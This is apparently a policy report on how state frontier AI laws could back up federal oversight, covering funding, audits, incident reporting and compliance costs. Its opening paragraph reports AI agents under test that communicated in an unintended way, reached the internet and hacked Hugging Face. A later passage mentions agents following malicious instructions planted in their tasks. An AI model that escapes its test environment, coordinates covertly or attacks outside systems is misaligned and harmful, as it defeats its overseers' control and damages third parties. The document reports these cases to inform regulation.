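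Access matters most for models that the public never sees. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) uses the case to show that some of the most serious risks can appear before release. States would learn about such models mainly from the developers' own summaries of internal risks.

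The federal government can also act on what it finds in ways that states cannot, such as by controlling exports. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of a family of its models to vetted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month after members of both parties questioned their legal basis.

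States could still do a good deal of testing on models that are already public, since anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it. CAISI did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A university laboratory with enough computing power could run that kind of test for a state.

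### Shared testers and outside auditors

If three states each spent what California requested, the total would be about $8.5 million, a little over half of CAISI's budget. That would be enough for a small joint laboratory but not for three separate ones. New York already has Empire AI, a publicly funded computing consortium for universities, and SB 53 created a body to design a state-backed computing cluster in California. A joint laboratory could run its tests on either.

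Financial regulators have shared this kind of work for years. In 2020, state regulators agreed to examine each of 78 large payment and cryptocurrency companies jointly instead of state by state. Narayan proposes sending confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. That would solve the technical problem of sharing the reports securely, but it would still be unclear whether California and Illinois may legally send theirs.

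Outside auditors cost the state little because the developer pays them. However, *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audit checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, not what the model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. Trade groups including NetChoice opposed the requirement as premature because certified auditors and agreed methods did not exist. The centre replied that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for auditors.

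The centre is probably right that auditors will appear. Its other concern is stronger. Several developers make promises, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", that are too vague for any auditor to catch a company breaking them. In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced two bills that would address both problems. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add third-party verification, and its *S. 10456* (2026) would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028.

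A state could also hire independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, to test models directly. These groups usually get access to an unreleased model only when its developer invites them. Unless a statute requires developers to give them access, they have the same weakness as the states when substituting for CAISI.

### Consumer finance after the federal retreat

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices banks and lenders, had about 1,700 staff at the start of 2025. That April its new leaders tried to dismiss all but about 200, but a court blocked the plan. The leaders also told staff to halve examinations of companies and leave more of the work to the states.

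By then the bureau had dropped several large lawsuits, and New York's attorney general picked up two of them. The bureau had accused Capital One of costing savers more than $2 billion by keeping them in a low-interest account while offering a nearly identical one at a much higher rate. It dropped the case on 27 February 2025, and New York sued 76 days later, on 14 May. The bureau had also sued the operator of the payment network Zelle, along with three large banks whose customers had lost more than $870 million to fraud. It dropped that case on 4 March, and New York sued the operator 162 days later, on 13 August.

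New York moved quickly for litigation, but federal staff had already investigated both companies and published detailed complaints. A state doesn't have that head start when no federal agency has opened a case. New York also sued mainly on behalf of its own residents, so savers elsewhere depended on their own attorneys general or on private lawsuits.

The examinations were harder to replace than the lawsuits. Federal banking law generally bars states from inspecting national banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court let New York sue national banks to enforce its own laws but did not let it demand their records on the attorney general's authority alone. State officials could therefore punish known misconduct but could not do the routine checks that uncover it. State AI enforcers are in a similar position today, although their limits come from their own states'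 statutes, which legislatures can amend.

### Self-driving cars after the federal rule loosened

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a person's supervision. In June 2025 it gave companies more time to report and stopped requiring reports of some crashes. California has had its own rule since 2014, which requires companies testing driverless cars with a state permit to report any collision that injures someone or damages property. By early 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had received more than 700 reports.

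| Crash in California | Federal deadline before June 2025 | Federal deadline from June 2025 | California's deadline in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless test car; someone goes to hospital | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
| Driverless test car; $500 of damage, nobody hurt | Monthly report | No report | 10 days |
| Driver-assistance car; towed away, nobody hurt, no airbag opened | 1 day | No report | No report |

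California kept its information about minor driverless crashes because its rule had never depended on the federal one and the state already had staff to receive the forms. But the state rule was slower than the federal one for serious crashes, and it did not cover driver-assistance cars, which state law does not treat as autonomous. Most of the federal reports on those cars concerned Teslas. California had not designed its rule as a fallback, so it filled only part of the gap.

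An earlier case shows that even a state that collects its own reports may need another government's help. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it video of the dragging, which it learned about only from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

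The permit gave California a power that no state has over AI developers. New York comes closest, since it bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the act does not let DIGIT cancel the statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without one is only $1,000 a day.

### What to put in the statute

Unlike Colorado's wetlands program, an AI law will seldom have an existing agency to run it, so a drafter should settle these points in the act itself:

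- **A funding source.** The act should charge large developers for the state's costs, say how to divide the bill, and include the attorney general's costs. It should also bar the legislature from borrowing the money. California has a fund that pays for consumer-protection enforcement, and the state borrowed $280 million from it over two years. The fund's projected balance fell from $216 million to $1.9 million. A later legislature could repeal the bar, but it would have to do so openly.

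- **Information duties owed directly to the state.** Developers should have to send the state a copy of whatever they give federal testers, and keep sending the same test results if the federal testing ends. New York makes developers keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but does not expressly let DIGIT demand them. One sentence would fix that: "The office may require a developer to produce any record that this act requires it to keep, within 10 days."

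- **Power to hire outside experts.** The office should be able to sign contracts in advance with universities and independent evaluators, so that it does not have to start a bidding process in the middle of an incident. The act should require developers to give those experts secure access to a model, and should exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or its rivals.

- **Someone else who may sue.** All three frontier laws leave lawsuits over developers' violations to the attorney general. The federal Clean Water Act lets residents sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. An AI law could copy this for violations that are easy to prove, such as failing to publish a framework, which would limit the speculative lawsuits that companies fear. Residents should also be able to ask a court to order the office to act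 when it misses a deadline, because a suit against a developer does not make the office read its reports.

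## Counting the costs of differing rules and reducing them

Under a fallback rule, companies' duties vary from place to place, because a state either adds its own duty to a federal one or keeps a duty that the rest of the country has dropped. The cost of this variation is the main economic argument for a single national rule. Most published estimates, though, count the whole cost of complying with state laws. The relevant figure is only the extra cost of complying with rules that are worded differently, since a yearly audit costs a developer about the same whether Illinois or Congress requires it.

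### Where the extra cost comes from

The most common extra burden is duplicate paperwork. *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a single AI compliance framework for Canada, gives figures from 15 organisations that had to satisfy several Canadian jurisdictions at once. Assessing one AI system separately for four jurisdictions took 192 to 256 hours. In each assessment, 60% to 70% of the content was the same but in a different structure and vocabulary, and the organisations still missed 15% of the requirements on average. The sample is small, and the figures may be high because the paper uses them as the baseline for judging its own framework.

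Conflicting duties are worse than duplicate ones but much rarer. They arise when a company cannot obey two laws with the same product and has to build two versions or leave a market.

The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. A company may delay a product because it does not know what a new law means or whether a court will uphold it. Trigger laws add to this uncertainty, since a dormant duty can take effect at short notice. A standing state law can reduce the uncertainty, because the company's duties under it stay the same when federal policy changes. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules generally help companies invest and that unclear liability paralyses them.

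Costs that don't shrink with the size of the business hurt small firms most. Legal work costing $100,000 is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 5% for one that earns $2 million. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) calls differing state laws a manageable expense for the largest companies and an insurmountable barrier for start-ups.

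The remaining burden falls on the public, because a strict rule in one state can push the harm it was meant to prevent into states without the rule.

### How a state rule can push harm into other states

The best evidence on shifting harm comes from cars. *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) examines a plan by 14 states to adopt California's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, which needed a federal waiver. A federal rule already set a minimum for the average fuel economy of each carmaker's new cars nationwide.

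The national average causes the problem. Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars, and the federal rule lets them emit 300 grams a mile on average. The states that buy 40 of those cars then set a limit of 250 grams. The carmaker complies, and its national average falls to 280 grams. It can then sell the other 60 cars at an average of 333 grams and still meet the federal limit. The strict states get cleaner cars, but total emissions stay the same.

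Real buyers and carmakers do not respond so neatly, so the three economists simulated which cars companies would sell, at what prices, and what people would buy from 2009 to 2020. Their 2009 working paper, *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, assumed that the strict states made up 41.5% of the car market. About 70% of the emissions savings leaked away. Better technology developed for the strict states spread to cars sold elsewhere, but this offset little of the loss because a more efficient fleet also gave carmakers more room under the federal average. Each gallon saved cost about 72% more than under an equivalent tightening of the federal standard. In the version published in 2012, counting the leakage roughly doubled the estimated cost of each avoided ton of emissions. Stanford's Precourt Energy Efficiency Center helped fund the research.

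An earlier draft, *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile*, attributed about a third of that leakage to people buying used cars or keeping old ones longer because new cars cost more. That part had nothing to do with state borders, since any national rule that covered only new cars would have the same effect. Nobody can check the forecast against events, because the states halted their plan when the Obama administration agreed in May 2009 to tighten the federal standard.

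The result depends heavily on how the federal rule works. In a separate paper with Robert Stavins, Goulder found that these problems usually don't arise if federal policy doesn't let manufacturers average their performance across states.

The state frontier AI laws involve no such average. Reporting an incident to New York does not entitle a developer to report fewer incidents elsewhere, and a safety framework published under California law is just as useful to a reader in Texas. Some harm could still move to other states, since a developer could avoid New York's act by testing a risky unreleased model entirely in another state.

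Congress could accidentally recreate the problem seen with carmakers. Suppose a federal law required outside tests of half of a developer's new models each year, and California required them for every model its agencies bought. The developer could count the California tests towards its federal half and skip tests on other models. Congress could avoid this by applying the federal requirement to each model separately.

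### Estimates for privacy laws and for AI

The most ambitious estimate of what differing state laws cost is about privacy. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold, 2022) estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, out-of-state laws would cost businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors include large technology companies, published the study, which urged Congress to preempt state privacy laws.

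The researchers counted how many of 15 kinds of privacy restriction each state had passed since 2003. They added other states' restrictions, weighted by those states' share of data-heavy business, to each state's count. They then adjusted the resulting index for how much software each industry used and compared it with industry profits. Each additional point on the index was associated with 0.39% lower profits. Finally, they applied this relationship to a scenario in which every state passes a law within 15 years.

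The result is not really an estimate of what a patchwork costs, because the index counts restrictions and does not measure how much the laws differ. Fifty identical laws would score the same as fifty conflicting ones with the same number of restrictions. The analysis controls for the year, the industry and the size of a state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. It also measures only profits, so it leaves out any benefit to the people whose data the laws protect.

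The $98 billion estimate is for the fifth year, when 32 states have laws, and the $112 billion estimate is for the fifteenth, when all of them do, so the range between them is not a margin of error. The statistical uncertainty in the 0.39% figure alone would give the later estimate a range of roughly $47 billion to $177 billion.

Castro and colleagues tested their model on California's 2018 privacy law and got an in-state cost of $46 billion a year. They compared this with a $55 billion estimate prepared for the state's attorney general, but that estimate was for initial compliance costs, most of which a business pays only once.

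So far the states have copied one another more than the forecast assumed. Crenshaw (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws by January 2026 and that most had followed Virginia's. The Chamber wants a federal privacy law, so it has no reason to understate the differences between state laws.

The Chamber, a business lobby, also estimated that the country could lose up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030 if Colorado's AI Act applied nationwide (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). The estimate starts from a projection by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank that promotes free enterprise, that the act would lower the state's productivity by 1%. The institute expected Colorado alone to lose 40,000 jobs. Colorado has a little under 2% of the national economy, so the same loss everywhere would come to about two million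 jobs, which is nearly three times the Chamber's figure and hard to reconcile with it. Colorado has since repealed the act. The Chamber's calculation estimates the cost of every state having a strict law, which would be much the same if Congress passed that law.

The largest figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that, as CFO Dive notes, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group claimed that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which the group calculated by taking a university forecast that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and attributing the whole gain to preemption. That would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy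 while state laws remained in force. The group got the other $39 billion by assuming that uniform rules would make federal contractors use AI 20% more, but gave no evidence for the 20%.

None of these figures concerns frontier safety reporting. The closest official estimate is for the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. According to Will Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, which AEI also published, the department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about $49,000 a year at $148 an hour, a market rate Rinehart cites for cybersecurity consultants.

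The Chamber, CCIA and another trade group, TechNet, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments firm guessed that reporting would cost a company up to $815,500 a year. Rinehart agrees that official estimates tend to be low, though part of the evidence is higher estimates from three chatbots. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review found large errors in both directions. Even the highest of these guesses is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

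### Whether frontier developers bear these costs

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are likely to cost less than a patchwork of unrelated laws because they share much of their wording. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes New York's 2026 rewrite of its law as a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the US AI market but only 20% of the population, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Nobody has published a method for the 40% estimate, but the exact share probably matters little because a developer normally releases one model for the whole country. A state can therefore change a developer's behavior nationwide as long as leaving the state would cost the developer more than obeying its law, and California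 could probably do this alone.

Some lawyers and developers already treat the three laws as one standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework" and advises clients to build a single compliance program for all three. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI, which supported it, published a governance framework designed to fit the three laws. By contrast, the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as another unique state standard, chiefly because of its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

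A developer that follows the strictest version of each duty complies with all three laws, so there is no real conflict among them. CCIA's warning that companies would have to certify one model for California and another for New York does not apply here, because none of the three laws prescribes how a model must behave. The differences that still cost money are these:

- **Incident reports.** Developers have to meet two different deadlines and send the reports to four different offices.
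- **Summaries of risks from internal use.** Each state receives its own. If all three keep to the default of every three months, a large developer files 12 a year. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that California requires them even when nothing has changed.
- **Registration.** New York and Illinois each require their own statement and fee. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a privately held developer has to list for New York everyone who owns 5% or more of it.
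- **Audits.** The Illinois requirement is probably the most expensive item, but nearly all of its cost comes from the duty and not from any difference between states.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California and New York could drift further apart, because California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions while New York lets regulators write rules directly. Other states may add their own definitions. A Michigan bill would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, with no computing threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, finds broad agreement on what developers should do but not on which models and risks to cover.

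The number of companies affected will also grow. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 computing operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some will come from smaller companies, which must also report incidents and will have fewer lawyers to track the differences between the rules.

### Counting the filings after one incident

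Suppose that in March 2028 a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured. Staff discover the incident after the danger has passed, so no 24-hour warning is due. The developer must send a report to each of California's emergency office, New York's AI office, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general.

If the first report takes 40 hours and each further version repeats 65% of it, about the overlap the Canadian organisations found, each extra version takes 14 hours. The last column uses the $148 rate from above. The bottom row adds seven more states, each with its own form and one office to receive it.

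| Arrangement | Reports to write | Offices to send them to | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate laws, each with its own form | 3 | 4 | 68 | $10,064 |
| Three laws with one shared form | 1 | 4 | 40 | $5,920 |
| Mutual recognition, in which one state takes the report and passes it on | 1 | 1 | 40 | $5,920 |
| Ten separate laws, each with its own form | 10 | 11 | 166 | $24,568 |

The three laws add about $4,100 per incident, which is trivial for any company able to train a frontier model. A legal dispute over when the 72 hours began would probably cost more. Ten separate forms would be a nuisance, mainly because staff would have to write them during an emergency.

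A shared form saves nearly as much time as mutual recognition, because sending a finished document to four offices takes hardly any longer than sending it to one. It also gives every state its own report. Under mutual recognition, California and Illinois would stop receiving reports filed in New York if New York repealed its law or stopped passing them on.

### Cutting the cost without losing the fallback

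The easiest improvement is a shared form, which may not need new legislation because each act lets a state office set up the reporting system. New York and California require the same four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The three states could agree on one form that covers these items, with space for anything only one state needs. They could also use the same template and dates for internal-risk summaries, so that a developer writes four a year and sends each to all three states.

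Mutual recognition makes more sense for audits, because a second audit is expensive. If New York or California later required audits, a developer should not have to pay for two. The present laws do not allow this because their equivalence clauses accept only federal rules, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows for New York. Illinois legislators considered a broader approach in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that would have treated a developer as compliant if it agreed to follow the European Union's safety requirements. But the bill would also have shielded compliant developers from liability for catastrophic harm they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, which is a large concession in return for less paperwork.

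A state can accept another state's audit and keep its own duty in reserve:

> An audit under another state's law satisfies this section as long as that law requires at least what this section requires and the developer sends the attorney general the full report. If that law no longer meets that standard, the developer shall complete its next yearly audit under this section.

Identical statutes remove the need to compare rules, but they diverge when legislatures amend them at different times. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier safety bill, called harmonisation among states critical to reducing the burden on developers. New York showed that a legislature can harmonise quickly, but it dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases in the process. States that want common text should agree to copy the stricter version where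 they differ, because otherwise each round of harmonising will weaken some state's law.

Thresholds need a common definition more than any other part of the rules, because they decide which companies have duties at all. They will also need changing, since algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months, according to the Reason Foundation. If each state picks its own new threshold, a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in a neighbouring one.

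Reason proposes that all the states follow the same national and international standards. But if the states adopted a federal definition that changed whenever the federal government revised it, a federal agency could exempt most developers in every state at once. The states should instead name a dated version and review it together each year.

States could make such an arrangement binding through an interstate compact, a contract between states that each legislature enacts. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) suggested compacts to reduce the cost of differing privacy laws. An AI compact would also prevent a state from quietly weakening its part, because the state would have to withdraw on the terms it had signed.

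Insurance regulators already have a compact under which a company can file certain policies once for most of the country. But in 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's legislature could not let the compact's commission adopt standards that override a state statute, at least without the consent of Congress. An AI compact would therefore do better to leave the duties in each state's law and use the joint body for forms, shared audits and recommended thresholds. The Constitution requires congressional consent for compacts that would expand state power at federal expense, and a compact limited to those tasks is less likely to need it.

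### The price of identical laws

Uniform text saves money but exposes every state to the same legal argument. Suppose each of the three laws has a 20% chance of being struck down in a constitutional challenge. The chance of losing all three is 20% if their texts are identical and courts treat them alike, but 0.8% if the laws differ enough that the outcomes are independent. An average of 2.4 laws survive either way, but a fallback needs only one, because a report that one state can compel is usually enough to inform the others.

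The risk lies between those figures. California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal appeals circuits, so a ruling against one state would not bind the courts that hear the others' cases unless it came from the Supreme Court. Judges in those courts would still consider the ruling, and companies would reuse the arguments that won.

States can get most of the savings of uniform rules and most of the legal protection of differing ones by standardising definitions, forms and reporting dates while varying the legal basis of each duty. Developers pay more when definitions, forms and dates differ, and a court would have little reason to strike down one state's form and uphold another's. One state could require developers to publish their risk assessments, another could require them to file the same document confidentially, and a third could require it from any company that sells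 AI to state agencies. This variation would add almost no cost because a developer would write one assessment for all three. If a court held that compulsory publication violates the First Amendment, the confidential filing would have a good chance of surviving, and the purchasing condition would rest on the state's power to choose what it buys.
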